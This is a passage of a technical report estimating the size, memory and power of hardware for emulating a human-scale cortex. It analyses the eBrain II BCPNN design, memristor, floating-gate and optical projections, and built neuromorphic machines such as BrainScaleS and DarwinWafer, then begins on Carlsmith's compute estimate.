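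Each minicolumn adds its bias to the weights from its active inputs. By Bayes' rule, if the inputs are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the minicolumn's value is correct, up to a constant. Real inputs are seldom independent, so the probabilities are approximate. The hypercolumn then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and picks a winner. In *Dynamic Heuristic Neuromorphic Solver for the Edge User Allocation Problem* (2026), which applies BCPNN to an optimisation problem, the network draws exactly one winner per hypercolumn at random according to these probabilities. In eBrain II, the winner, if there is one, sends a spike.

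Each synapse estimates the probabilities from traces, running averages that rise with a spike and then decay, because a spiking network keeps no record of past activity to count. BCPNN chains three traces together. The Z trace smooths out each spike, so that two spikes a little apart in time still count as a coincidence. The E trace preserves the coincidence for longer, which is useful when a reward arrives late. The P trace averages over time to estimate the probabilities in the formulas. The joint traces, the weight and the time of the last update make up the 192 bits that eBrain II stores for every pair of an input and a minicolumn.

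### What one hypercolumn requires

A hypercolumn has 10,000 inputs and 100 minicolumns, so its million entries form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each minicolumn. The model advances in steps of 1 millisecond, and the traces decay in every step. Updating every entry at each step would mean reading, changing and writing back the whole matrix a thousand times a second.

Stathis and colleagues avoid this with lazy evaluation. If the elapsed time is known, exponential decay over 500 milliseconds takes one calculation, the same as decay over 1 millisecond. The hardware therefore leaves an entry alone until a spike requires updating it, then uses the stored time to apply all the missed decay at once. An incoming spike requires updating one row, and an outgoing spike one column. A hypercolumn receives on average 10,000 spikes a second through its 10,000 inputs and sends 100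 from its 100 minicolumns. Each entry needs about two updates a second instead of 1,000, which cuts the memory traffic about 500-fold (own arithmetic). Only the running totals used to pick the winner still need an update every millisecond, and they fit in on-chip SRAM.

The requirements follow from these rates. The third column of the table is a reconstruction from this report's own calculations, and the other figures come from Stathis and colleagues. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

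| Requirement | One hypercolumn | How it arises | 2 million hypercolumns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 25 MB | 1 million entries of 24 bytes, plus smaller tables | 50 TB |
| Memory traffic | 100 MB/s | 2 million updates a second, each reading and writing 24 bytes | 200 TB/s |
| Computation | 81 MFLOP/s | about 40 operations per update | 162 TFLOP/s |
| Spike traffic | 100 kB/s | 10,000 spikes a second of 10 bytes each | 200 GB/s |

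The model performs less than one arithmetic operation for each byte it moves, so memory is the main difficulty. A handful of current AI accelerators could do the arithmetic, but holding the model's 50 terabytes of data would take well over a hundred.

### From the spike queue to the chip

Each hypercolumn receives an average of 10 spikes per millisecond, but the number varies, so it must be able to queue more than that. Stathis and colleagues assumed that spikes arrive independently at random, in a Poisson distribution, and gave each hypercolumn a queue with room for 36. At that size, they calculate a 30% chance of losing a spike in a month. This appears to be the chance for a single hypercolumn, in which case a human-scale machine would lose about one spike every four seconds, a negligible share of the 20 billion delivered each second (own arithmetic). The Poisson assumption is questionable,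 though, because groups of cortical neurons often fire together, and synchronised bursts could overflow the queue far more often than calculated. A second queue, four times as long, delays spikes by an average of 4 milliseconds to imitate their travel time through the brain.

The rest of the design must handle the worst-case millisecond, in which 36 spikes arrive and one goes out. The incoming spikes affect 3,600 entries, and the outgoing spike affects 10,000. The circuits process all of this in 0.8 milliseconds, and they need only 0.2 milliseconds for the work of an average millisecond. They can then switch off until the next step.

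The entries sit in DRAM stacked in eight layers on top of a logic die, with vertical wires running through the stack. Stathis and colleagues considered the stacked memories already on the market, including the High Bandwidth Memory in AI accelerators, but those had at most eight channels per stack, so 32 to 64 hypercolumns would have had to take turns using each channel. A separate memory for every hypercolumn would have been so small that the circuits for reading it took up more area than the bits. They compromised on a block called a vault, with 128 megabits on each of the eight layers. A vault has room for five hypercolumns, but the design uses four because powers of two make addressing simpler. Each vault can deliver 4.35 gigabytes a second, more than the 2.6 its four hypercolumns need in the worst millisecond.

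DRAM also has to open a whole row of cells before it can read any of them, and every new row costs time and energy. If each row of the synaptic matrix occupies one DRAM row, an incoming spike opens just one. An outgoing spike needs one entry from each of 10,000 rows and has to open them all. The designers' solution, called row-merge, takes a group of X matrix rows, cuts each row into X blocks, and stores the first blocks together in one DRAM row, the second blocks in the next, and so on. An incoming spike then opens X rows, and an outgoing spike opens 10,000 ÷ X. Including the write-back, the total for a hypercolumn is:

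row openings per second = 2 × (10,000 × X + 100 × 10,000 ÷ X)

With X = 1, the simple layout, this comes to 2.02 million. The minimum is 400,000, at X = 10.

Below the memory, each hypercolumn has two sets of arithmetic units, which update two entries at a time. Each set has three multipliers, two adders, two units for exponentials, and one each for logarithms and division. While these work on one row, a buffer loads the next. The logic runs at only 200 MHz because there is plenty of room for it. A vault covers 2.58 square millimetres, and about 38% of the logic die beneath it is empty, so the memory determines the size of the chip. Moving the logic to a newer node would save energy, but the chip would shrink only if the DRAM became denser or gained more layers.

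### Where the 3 kilowatts come from

Stathis and colleagues report that a human-scale model draws 15.3 kilowatts with all 2 million hypercolumns active and 3 kilowatts with 20% active. The lower figure is about 1.5 milliwatts per hypercolumn, averaged over the whole model. They call the higher figure artificial because it corresponds to every neuron firing at once, and they treat 20% activity as a highly active cortex.

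The description of the higher figure, 15.3 kilowatts, as an absurd extreme looks wrong. It is more like an upper limit for a normally active cortex. At full activity, a hypercolumn sends 100 spikes a second from 100 minicolumns, so each minicolumn fires about once a second. If one minicolumn in each hypercolumn is winning at any moment, 1% of them are active. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that typically less than 1% of the cortex's pyramidal cells, its main excitatory neurons, are active at any instant. The requirements of 162 TFLOP/s and 200 TB/s also assume full activity, so they belong with the 15.3-kilowatt figure, although the eBrain II paper's abstract pairs them with 3 kilowatts.

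The lower figure is also almost exactly a fifth of the higher one, which suggests that the designers scaled all the power with activity. The design does cut power to idle logic, but idle DRAM still uses power, so a real machine at 20% activity would probably draw somewhat more than 3 kilowatts.

At full activity, eBrain II uses about 8 nanojoules each time a spike arrives at a stored entry (own calculation), including the energy for learning. The server that Kurth and colleagues measured used 330 nanojoules per synaptic event and didn't have to update the three traces that eBrain II does. eBrain II's figure is much lower, but the events aren't equivalent, because one of its entries represents many biological synapses.

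eBrain II is an unusually detailed design study, and none of these figures comes from a working machine. Stathis and colleagues wrote a full hardware description up to the level of one chip and checked it against a software version of the model. They then laid out the logic at 40 nm and simulated the finished layout gate by gate, which is close to the best evidence available before manufacture. The 28 nm logic figures are scaled from the 40 nm results. The evidence is least direct for the memory, which uses the most energy. Its SRAM figures come from a manufacturer-style table of memory blocks and its DRAM figures from circuit-level models.

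The designers had not worked out the links between chips either. They argue that these would add very little, since spikes need a thousandth of the bandwidth that memory does. This seems sound for bandwidth, because a chip with 128 hypercolumns would have to receive only about 13 megabytes a second (own arithmetic), which an ordinary data link can easily carry.

### 62,500 chips or 15,625

The preprint gives a count of 62,500 chips, but its design implies a quarter of that. Each chip has 32 vaults and each vault serves four hypercolumns, so a chip serves 128. Two million hypercolumns would therefore need 15,625 chips.

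The larger number, 62,500 chips, comes from dividing 2 million hypercolumns by 32 vaults per chip, as though each vault held a single hypercolumn. Two other figures in the preprint support the smaller number, 15,625. Each chip has 32 gigabits (4 gigabytes) of DRAM, so 62,500 chips would hold 250 terabytes, five times what the model needs, while 15,625 would hold 62.5 terabytes (own arithmetic). The preprint also describes a mouse-scale version with 32,000 smaller hypercolumns, 16 to a vault, on 62 chips. That is 2,000 vaults, or about 32 per chip, so the chip count for this version is correct.

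The journal version, which Stathis and colleagues published in July 2020, repeats both the 62,500 figure and the four hypercolumns per vault, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is a division error.

At 82.56 square millimetres per chip, 15,625 chips would cover about 1.3 square metres and 62,500 would cover about 5.2 (the calculations in this paragraph are this report's own). Clock, power and connection circuits would bring each chip to nearly 100 square millimetres and the totals to 1.6 and 6.3 square metres. These areas count each stack of nine dies only once. Counting every die, the smaller machine contains about 12 square metres of silicon, or about 165 standard 300 mm wafers with no waste. A large chip factory can start that many in a day. The power figures are for hypercolumns rather than chips, so the slip shouldn't affect them. With 15,625 chips, each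 would give off about 1 watt at full activity, which is easy to cool.

The claim that the machine is affordable is fairly plausible, although Stathis and colleagues give no price, and designing and stacking custom DRAM is expensive even for small orders. The claim applies to a model with 2 trillion stored entries. If a faithful model of the cortex needed a separate entry for each of 100 trillion synapses, and activity per entry stayed the same, then storage, footprint and power would all grow about 50-fold, to 2,500 terabytes, 65 square metres and 150 kilowatts (own arithmetic).

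### How much of the gain comes from custom hardware

The case for custom hardware depends on how poorly the alternatives perform. Stathis and colleagues wrote a version of BCPNN for the Nvidia Tesla K80, a 2014 graphics card with two processors. One processor held 400 hypercolumns, which filled 10 of its 12 gigabytes of memory, so a human-scale model would need 5,000 such processors (own arithmetic). The 3 megawatts are extrapolated from a mouse-scale model, which needed 3 kilowatts on K80s. eBrain II needs 12 watts at mouse scale, so its power advantage there is a factor of 250 rather than 1,000.

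The GPU also delivered only 23 billion useful operations a second, out of a rated 4,365 billion. Stathis and colleagues give this as 5%, but the two figures work out to about 0.5%. Part of the loss is hard to avoid, because reading the matrix by columns is a poor fit for a GPU's memory, and the circuits that do the arithmetic also have to manage the spike queues. The program may still have room for improvement, so the 3 megawatts are best read as the power it would need on cards of that type.

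Stathis and colleagues also compared eBrain II with SpiNNaker 2, a chip with many small general-purpose processor cores, made for simulating spiking networks. SpiNNaker 2 was still in development, so they worked from early specifications and an email discussion with its principal architect. They assigned 72 hypercolumns to each chip, with two cores for each hypercolumn. They estimated that SpiNNaker 2 would use 220 kilojoules and take about 10 seconds to simulate one second of biological time at 20% activity. eBrain II would use 3.05 kilojoules and take one second.

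The headline ratio of 721 compares energy multiplied by running time. That is a fair measure if both matter, but if only electricity matters, the relevant ratio is that of the energies, which is 72 (own arithmetic). The tenfold slowdown is also hard to reproduce. The paper assumes seven instructions per floating-point operation and 144 cores at 250 MHz, each completing 1.95 instructions per cycle. On those assumptions, even full activity would use only about 60% of the chip's capacity (own arithmetic). Bursts of spikes and slow library routines for exponentials and logarithms may explain some of the difference. However, the estimate leaves out the management of spike queues, which greatly reduced the GPU's performance.

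SpiNNaker 2 now exists, and *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and handle more than 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, in steps of 1 millisecond. The 72 hypercolumns would need about 144 million entry updates a second at full activity (own arithmetic), less than a tenth of that rate. A BCPNN update probably takes much more work than an ordinary synaptic event, so this doesn't prove that the chip could keep up, but the old estimate seems due for recalculation.

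### What BCPNN can do

The usefulness of an efficient cortex emulation depends on how good the model is. The best evidence for BCPNN concerns associative memory, the ability to recall a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy. Lansner and colleagues compared seven learning rules in single-layer networks, showing each pattern once. They measured how many patterns a network could store while recalling 90% of them without error from distorted cues. In another test, the networks saw only distorted copies of a pattern and had to recall the original, which is a simple form of learning a category from examples.

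The BCPNN rule and a closely related Bayesian rule had the highest capacity in almost all conditions. The oldest rule tested, which strengthens a connection whenever both units are active, had the lowest. Both top rules come from earlier work by two of the authors, and the patterns were artificial random ones, so an independent test on natural data would be useful. But the networks were simple and all the rules were tested under the same conditions, so the result is fairly convincing for this kind of memory.

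In the same benchmark, a network of 20 hypercolumns with 20 units each stored at most 0.64 bits of retrievable information per weight. If that held for the 2 trillion entries of a human-scale BCPNN, the model could store about 160 gigabytes of patterns in its 50 terabytes of memory (own arithmetic). eBrain II would thus use about 300 bits of DRAM for each bit of retrievable information. Some of that DRAM supports continuous learning, but a more compact number format could evidently save a good deal of it.

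Researchers have also used BCPNN to model sequence learning, smell, decision-making in the basal ganglia and the learning of word lists in working memory. Each model covers one ability or one part of the brain. They support BCPNN as a plausible account of some cortical functions, but don't show what 2 million connected hypercolumns would learn.

### Smaller accelerators, and the planned successor

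BCPNN has since run on real custom circuits, but at a far smaller scale, using FPGAs, chips whose logic can be rewired after manufacture. Al Hafiz, Lansner and colleagues used a data-centre FPGA to run a version of BCPNN that works with firing rates instead of spikes. The hidden layer had 32 hypercolumns with 128 or 256 minicolumns each. On handwritten digits it reached 94.5% accuracy, the same as on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Training took 0.42 milliseconds and 11.3 millijoules per image on the FPGA, compared with 1.50 milliseconds and 124.6 millijoules on the GPU. Across three tasks, which included chest X-rays and breast ultrasound images, the FPGA used 5.8 to 16.5 times less energy per image than the GPU.

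The A100 is a much newer chip than the K80, so this is better evidence that custom circuits suit BCPNN. However, the GPU took 1.5 to 1.65 milliseconds per image whatever the size of the network, and whether or not it was learning. This suggests it spent most of its time on fixed overheads, which would matter less in a larger network. The FPGA's lead also shrank when the timing included data transfers. When the network also rewired its connections, a step that ran on the host computer, the FPGA system took longer in total than the GPU on the two medical tasks.

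Memory was the limit here too. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, the learning version filled about 90% of the FPGA's on-chip memory blocks, and its clock had to drop to 60 MHz. Al Hafiz, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded FPGA Acceleration of Brain-Like Neural Networks*, had the same problem on a smaller chip for portable devices. With fixed weights, the FPGA was up to 17.5 times as fast as the ARM processor on the same chip and cut the board's energy use by up to 94%. With learning on, it was only 2.6 times as fast in training, and the traces used so much memory that they recommend on-chip learning only for small models.

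In the version with fixed weights, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers barely reduced accuracy. Switching to a 16-bit fixed-point format, which has a much narrower range, did not affect accuracy on the digits but lowered it on the breast images from 84.0% to 78.8%.

In 2019, Stathis and colleagues planned a successor, eBrain III, that would replace 32-bit floating-point numbers with 22-bit integers, merge the column updates into the row updates, and use memory that keeps its contents without power. They expected it to run a human-scale cortex on about 500 watts. The shorter numbers would cut memory traffic by 31%, and eliminating separate column updates would halve what remained, bringing power down from 3 kilowatts to about 1 (own arithmetic). The remaining factor of two would have to come from the new memory and from arithmetic that uses less energy. The 22-bit format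 has more bits than the one that failed on the breast images, but a network that keeps learning must also register very small changes in its traces, so the format needs to be tested on hard tasks.

No eBrain III chip seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the BCPNN papers of that year deal with learning rules and applications. The 2020 journal version had replaced the 500-watt target with a longer-term one of around 100 watts, which would require computing inside the memory itself, with devices called memristors.

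## Analogue, memristor and optical designs at cortex scale

eBrain II does its arithmetic in digital circuits, whereas an analogue design can leave most of that work to physics. Suppose each synapse is a small conductor whose conductance represents the weight. When an input line carries a voltage, the current through the synapse equals the voltage times the conductance, so the device itself does the multiplication. If many synapses feed one output wire, their currents add up on it. With 0.1 volts on two input lines and conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens, the output wire carries 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 microamperes. The circuit needs no adder, and the weights stay where they are.

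On this basis, the silicon area for a cortex can be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than with a digital circuit for every synapse. The estimates below are all for machines that no one has built.

### Nanowire grids on top of ordinary silicon

*CMOL CrossNets* (Lee, Ma and Likharev, 2005) proposed building neuron cell bodies from ordinary CMOS transistors and laying a grid of nanowires over them to serve as axons and dendrites. A molecular switch acts as the synapse wherever two nanowires cross. A low voltage reads the switch, and a higher one turns it on or off. The nanowires are much finer than any contact CMOS can make, so the designers rotate the grid slightly so that most wires can be reached from a pair of CMOS cells below.

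*Cortical Models Onto CMOL and CMOS* (Hammerstrom and Gao, 2007) estimated the price-performance of various chips running a highly simplified spiking model of the neocortex. A mixed-signal CMOL design, which combines analogue and digital circuits with a nanowire grid, did best. *CMOS / CMOL architectures for spiking cortical column* (Gao, Zaveri and Hammerstrom) examined similar options for a single column. However, all-digital CMOS can reach a comparable throughput through simple time multiplexing, which weakens the case for inventing a new manufacturing process.

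The comparison also leaves out learning and the links between columns. *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures* describes Hammerstrom's related analysis of one column in four designs, digital and mixed-signal, each with and without nanowires. He approximated a 22 nm process by scaling down a 250 nm one. The column does not learn, because another computer calculates its weights and loads them, and it has no links to other columns. Both omissions could add substantial hardware, since learning accounts for much of eBrain II's memory and wiring could double the area of Smith's chips.

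Hammerstrom's survey also includes a theorem that wire area grows as *N*³ in a large flat array where each neuron receives input from its *N* nearest neighbours, each connection has its own metal line, and there are far fewer than *N* layers of metal. Going from the 100 inputs that Smith assumed to a realistic 10,000 therefore multiplies the wire area by a million (own arithmetic). To avoid this growth, designers send spikes as addressed packets over shared wires, a scheme called address-event representation.

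### A synapse made from one transistor

In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, Hasler and Marr (2013) prefer the floating-gate transistor, which factories already make by the billion for flash memory. Flash stores data as charge on the floating gate, a piece of conductor inside an insulator. The charge stays there for years and controls how much current the transistor passes. Hasler's group uses one such transistor to store a synapse's weight, produce its current pulse and adjust the weight during learning. The transistor can hold hundreds of distinct levels, or 7 to 10 bits.

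Hasler and Marr expect each synapse at a 10 nm node to fit into a square 30 nm on a side. At that size, 100 trillion synapses would cover 0.09 square metres, little more than one 300 mm wafer (own arithmetic). The chip that supports the projection is much less dense, with 30,000 synapses at 350 nm that each take up 133 square micrometres. Each synapse covers about 1,088 squares as wide as the technology node, compared with nine for the projected cell. If the existing design shrank in proportion to 10 nm, 100 trillion synapses would need about 11 square metres (own arithmetic).

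Hasler and Marr expected optimisation to close the gap, because commercial flash cells already took up only about ten such squares. They also saw very little risk that the industry would fail to produce a 10 nm floating-gate device. Flash makers instead stopped shrinking flat cells at around 15 nm and began to stack them vertically, which gives more bits per square millimetre but is a different structure from the one in the roadmap.

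They estimate that biological neurons are eight or nine orders of magnitude more power-efficient than the limit for digital computation, and argue that analogue circuits at 10 nm could match them. This comparison requires communication to stay local and spikes to be rare, and they take one spike every two seconds as the average for a biological neuron. They conclude that a system on the scale of the human brain is "quite possible" with further research, but the efficiency of the arithmetic alone doesn't establish the machine's total power use, since a cortex also has long connections.

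Their argument about biological detail is stronger. In digital simulation, a neuron model with realistic ion channels takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the simplest spiking neuron. In analogue circuits the difference is small, because a transistor's channel behaves somewhat like an ion channel. If faithful emulation needs such detail, the case for analogue hardware will improve considerably.

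### A million neurons per square centimetre

A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, so it can also hold a weight without power. Indiveri, Linares-Barranco and colleagues (2013), in *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures*, estimated what a crossbar of memristors above 40 nm CMOS could hold:

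- a neuron circuit of 10 × 10 micrometres gives 1 million neurons per square centimetre
- nanowires 100 nm apart give 100 × 100 = 10,000 crossings above each neuron, hence 10,000 synapses

Each synapse then occupies 0.01 square micrometres, 1/800 of the area of a synapse in Shen and Nair's column. A cortex of 10 billion neurons would need 10,000 chips with a total area of 1 square metre (own arithmetic).

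The power estimate covers only communication between chips. A link draws about 40 milliamperes when it carries 10 million spikes a second. If the million neurons on a chip each fire once a second, the link draws 4 milliamperes, or 4 to 8 milliwatts at 1 to 2 volts. For 10,000 chips, the total is 40 to 80 watts, within a factor of four of the brain's 20 watts.

But this assumes that each spike crosses only one link. Indiveri and colleagues connect each chip only to its nearest neighbours. On a grid of 100 by 100 chips, a message to a randomly chosen chip crosses about 67 links, and if every spike made one such trip, communication would take roughly 3 to 5 kilowatts (own arithmetic). A good layout would lower this by keeping most traffic local, but spikes with targets in several distant regions would raise it by making more than one trip. The synapses could need only 5 watts for 100 trillion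 events a second, if each event took 50 femtojoules, the upper limit that Indiveri and colleagues give for switching one bit (own arithmetic). The neuron circuits would need additional power.

The neuron circuits are harder to shrink than the synapses. A neuron that processes sensory signals in real time must hold a trace of its input for about 10 milliseconds, which is a long time for a small circuit. A capacitor of about 1 picofarad can do this if the transistors run below their normal switching threshold, at currents of a few picoamperes. At an assumed density of 10 femtofarads per square micrometre, that capacitor alone would fill the 100 square micrometres allotted to the neuron (own arithmetic).

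Indiveri's co-authors had made an array of 256 by 256 memristors, spaced 200 nm apart. The array had no top wires, so they contacted the devices one at a time with the tip of an atomic force microscope. They tested the synapse combining memristor and CMOS circuitry only in circuit simulation.

### Light for the long connections

An electrical wire must be charged to carry a signal, and each branch adds to the charge needed. Light can spread through many branches without charging them, although each new destination still requires more photons. This makes thousands of direct connections feasible, so no neuron has to wait for a shared wire.

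*Optoelectronic Intelligence* (Shainline, 2020) sketches a cortex on this principle. Shainline's group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology combines light with superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin. When a neuron fires, a silicon light source sends a pulse through waveguides to a detector at every synapse. One photon is enough to trigger the detector, and the synapse then adds a current, scaled by its weight, to a superconducting loop. Cooling multiplies the power by about 1,000, but room-temperature detectors need several thousand photons per event, so Shainline argues that the savings in light offset the power used for cooling.

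The waveguides determine the size of the machine:

neurons per wafer = 2√2 × r² × (p ÷ (w × k))²

Here *r* is the wafer's radius (150 mm), *p* the number of waveguide layers, *w* the spacing between waveguides (1.5 micrometres) and *k* the number of connections per neuron. With six layers and 1,000 connections per neuron, a wafer holds about 1 million neurons. Ten billion neurons therefore need 10,000 wafers, the number a large factory handles in a day. Shainline expects the assembly to fit into a cube two metres on a side.

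He puts the power at 1 watt per wafer if the light sources turn one ten-thousandth of their electrical energy into light. A cortex running 30,000 times faster than a biological one would then use 10 kilowatts in the devices and 10 megawatts with cooling. The 1 watt figure is consistent with the energy per pulse. A pulse contains about 1 femtojoule of light and so takes 10 picojoules of electricity, which means 1 watt lets a million neurons each fire 100,000 times a second, about 30,000 times a biological rate of three spikes a second (own arithmetic).

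The weakest input is the number of connections per neuron, which is squared in the formula. With 10,000 connections per neuron, a wafer would hold only 10,000 neurons and the cortex would need a million wafers, unless engineers could stack 60 layers of waveguides instead of six (own arithmetic). Shainline himself cites a study of stacked electronic wafers that fits 250 million neurons on one wafer, with 1,000 synapses each, if they fire no more than 10 times a second. Forty such wafers would hold 10 billion neurons (own arithmetic). Electronics would therefore be far more compact for a cortex running at biological speed, while the advantage of optical hardware is that it could run faster.

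Shainline's group has demonstrated the main components, including an optical link between a light source and a detector on one chip, but has not integrated them into a network of working neurons. The link's efficiency was 5 × 10⁻⁷, while Shainline wants 10⁻³ for large systems. At the measured efficiency, a cortex-scale system would draw about 2 megawatts in its devices and 2 gigawatts with cooling (own arithmetic).

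The table gives the three projections for 10 billion neurons. An asterisk marks our own arithmetic or an assumption we added to put the projections on the same scale.

| Design | Synapses per neuron | Area | Power | Speed | What had been built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-transistor synapses (Hasler and Marr) | 10,000* | 0.09 m², synapses only* | brain-like efficiency as a goal | biological* | chip with 30,000 synapses |
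| Memristor crossbars (Indiveri and colleagues) | 10,000 | 1 m²* | 40–80 W, links between chips only* | biological | test arrays and small neuron chips |
| Superconducting optoelectronics (Shainline) | 1,000 | 640 m²* | 10 kW, or 10 MW with cooling | 30,000 times biological | separate components |

### What the built machines achieve

Stanford University's Neurogrid comes closest to the analogue ideal. Its 16 chips model more than a million neurons and billions of synapses in real time on about 3 watts, according to Indiveri and colleagues, which is about 3 microwatts per neuron. The digital SpiNNaker machine, whose designers planned about a million processor cores drawing 90 kilowatts, would need about 90 microwatts per neuron with simple synapses (own arithmetic).

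Neurogrid's billion synapses must share circuits. Its 16 chips have a total area of about 2,700 square millimetres, which leaves less than 3 square micrometres per synapse (own arithmetic), while the smallest individual synapse circuit in Hasler and Marr's comparison of built chips takes 108 square micrometres. Neurogrid also offers less freedom in how neurons connect and which models they follow. Sharing circuits is a sensible way to save area, but Neurogrid doesn't show that a machine with billions of separately adjustable weights could run on 3 watts.

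BrainScaleS gives each synapse its own circuit. One 20 cm wafer holds nearly 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses, and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Indiveri and colleagues put its power at about 1 kilowatt, excluding external components. A basic neuron has 224 inputs, and users can join up to 64 neuron circuits into one with 14,336 inputs. With that many inputs per neuron, which is close to the biological number, a wafer holds only about 3,000 neurons (own arithmetic).

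Even then, many of the synapses may be unreachable. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) examines how connections are lost when software assigns a model network to the wafer. Up to 64 neurons share each bus. At the receiving end, a bus must connect through sparse switches to a synapse driver, a circuit that feeds two rows of synapses. If the software finds no free driver that the bus can reach, all connections from those neurons to that part of the wafer are lost.

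They tested random networks in which any neuron connects to any other with a fixed probability. At a probability of 5%, synapse losses began at about 4,000 neurons and exceeded 25% at 10,000. The 10,000-neuron network has about 5 million synapses, a ninth of the number on the wafer (own arithmetic). At a probability of 1%, more than 10% of the synapses were lost at 10,000 neurons, although theory predicted almost no loss until about 13,000.

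Part of the problem is therefore the first-generation mapping software, and Vogginger and Mayr expect a newer version to do better. Random wiring is also harder to map than cortical wiring, in which neurons connect more densely to their neighbours. But above 20,000 neurons the measured losses match the theory well, so better software would help less there. The wafer's successor, BrainScaleS-2, has more flexible address circuits in each synapse. These take up extra area, but a smaller technology node reduces how much.

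DarwinWafer, from Zhejiang University, is a wafer-scale system that uses digital rather than analogue arithmetic. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025, *DarwinWafer*) built it by mounting 64 chips on a 300 mm silicon base that carries the wiring between them. The system holds 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses, and they measured about 100 watts of power use and 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation. Shainline's projected cortex would use about 10 picojoules per event with cooling (own arithmetic), so a digital machine already matches it on energy if the two kinds of event are comparable.

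The reported peak of 64 trillion operations a second is inconsistent with the reported 4.9 picojoules per operation and 100 watts. At that energy per operation, the peak would take about 310 watts, so the 100 watts must correspond to about 20 trillion operations a second (own arithmetic). The published efficiency of 0.64 trillion operations per second per watt divides the peak by 100 watts and is probably too high.

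DarwinWafer has only about 43 synapses per neuron. Matching a cortex's 10 billion neurons would take 67 wafers, but matching its 100 trillion synapses would take about 15,600 (own arithmetic). The largest test so far was a mouse brain model with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses, which occupied 32 of the 64 chips but used only about a sixth of their nominal synapses. The model's connectivity had a correlation of 0.645 with a real mouse brain's, so the wiring is roughly similar, but this is weak evidence of whether the model behaves like a mouse brain.

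Two larger digital machines connect their chips conventionally, on circuit boards. Intel's Hala Point, presented in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, presented in 2025, has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts.

The last column extrapolates each machine to 100 trillion synapses in proportion, with no allowance for the extra links between units.

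| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Power for 100 trillion synapses* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | over 1 million | billions, with shared circuits | 3 W | at most 300 kW |
| BrainScaleS, one wafer | nearly 200,000 | 44 million | about 1 kW | 2.3 GW, at 10,000 times biological speed |
| DarwinWafer | 150 million | 6.4 billion | about 100 W | 1.6 MW |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2.6 kW | 2.0 MW |
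| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2 kW | about 2 MW |

The power figures for the three digital machines are all about 2 megawatts, although two of the figures are not independent because those machines use the same chip design. This is a hundred thousand times the power the brain uses, but a modest data centre could supply it.

### Variation, programming and yield

Analogue devices differ from one another, even on the same wafer. Memristors vary much more than CMOS synapses do, and as they shrink, they may end up with only two stable states instead of a range of weights. The resistance of the crossbar's thin wires also grows with length, so the voltage that reaches a device depends on its position, and the same writing pulse changes some weights more than others. Indiveri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how small a memristor can get before it loses the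 precision a synapse needs.

One proposal is to use the variation between devices instead of correcting it. Biological synapses are unreliable too, and some methods of probabilistic inference depend on random behaviour. This works well for a machine that learns from scratch, because learning can adapt to each device's quirks. It works less well for copying a trained network onto a second chip, where the same settings would produce somewhat different behaviour. Hasler and Marr prefer to measure and correct each floating gate, which should drift by no more than 100 microvolts in ten years.

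Programming a cortex's 100 trillion synapses one after another would take about three years with one 1-microsecond pulse per synapse, the pulse length Indiveri and colleagues used for their memristors. Programming 10,000 chips in parallel would cut this to under three hours (own arithmetic). However, analogue weights often need several rounds of writing and checking, which adds to the time.

A wafer-sized machine is also hard to manufacture. Zhu and colleagues reduced the risk from faulty chips by testing them before assembly and adding spares. But heat warped the assembled wafer so much that they couldn't reliably bond it to a circuit board, so they connected it with spring-loaded pins instead. A machine with thousands of wafers would need this procedure to work thousands of times. Shainline's design would also need a million working light sources on every wafer.

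In *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024) reviewed semiconductor, superconducting and optical hardware and found that no approach has an overwhelming advantage. They think researchers may not have found the right direction yet, and see some promise in hybrids.

Special-purpose designs also compete with general-purpose processors, which keep improving. Hammerstrom recounts that in the late 1980s and early 1990s, companies and laboratories built digital neural network processors that were much faster than the desktop computers of the time. General-purpose processors overtook them within a few years, helped by high production volumes and existing software.

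## The view that ordinary computers already suffice

Emulating a cortex on general-purpose processors would take about 45 megawatts at the efficiency that Kurth and colleagues measured. That figure covers every synaptic event in every column. People who think ordinary computers already suffice for human-level AI argue that reproducing those events is unnecessary, because a column influences the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends out. A program that produced the same outputs from the same inputs could replace the column, even if its internal workings were nothing like those of cortex.

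The clearest example comes from vision. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) describes the primary visual cortex as something like hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which handles a tiny part of the field of view. Each patch has to learn separately to detect edges. A convolutional network, the classic kind of image-recognition program, stores a single edge detector and applies it at every position, so it needs one set of weights instead of hundreds of thousands. It's unclear how far this saving extends beyond vision. Visual cortex makes up only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes acknowledges that he has no comparably simple explanation for most of the rest.

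### Four ways to estimate how much computing is enough

The most careful attempt to estimate this is Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). He counts a computer as matching the brain if it performs equally well on cognitive tasks, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week.

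He compares the exercise to studying an old bridge before building a new one. The builder can count the old bridge's bricks to learn how many are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the main calculation:

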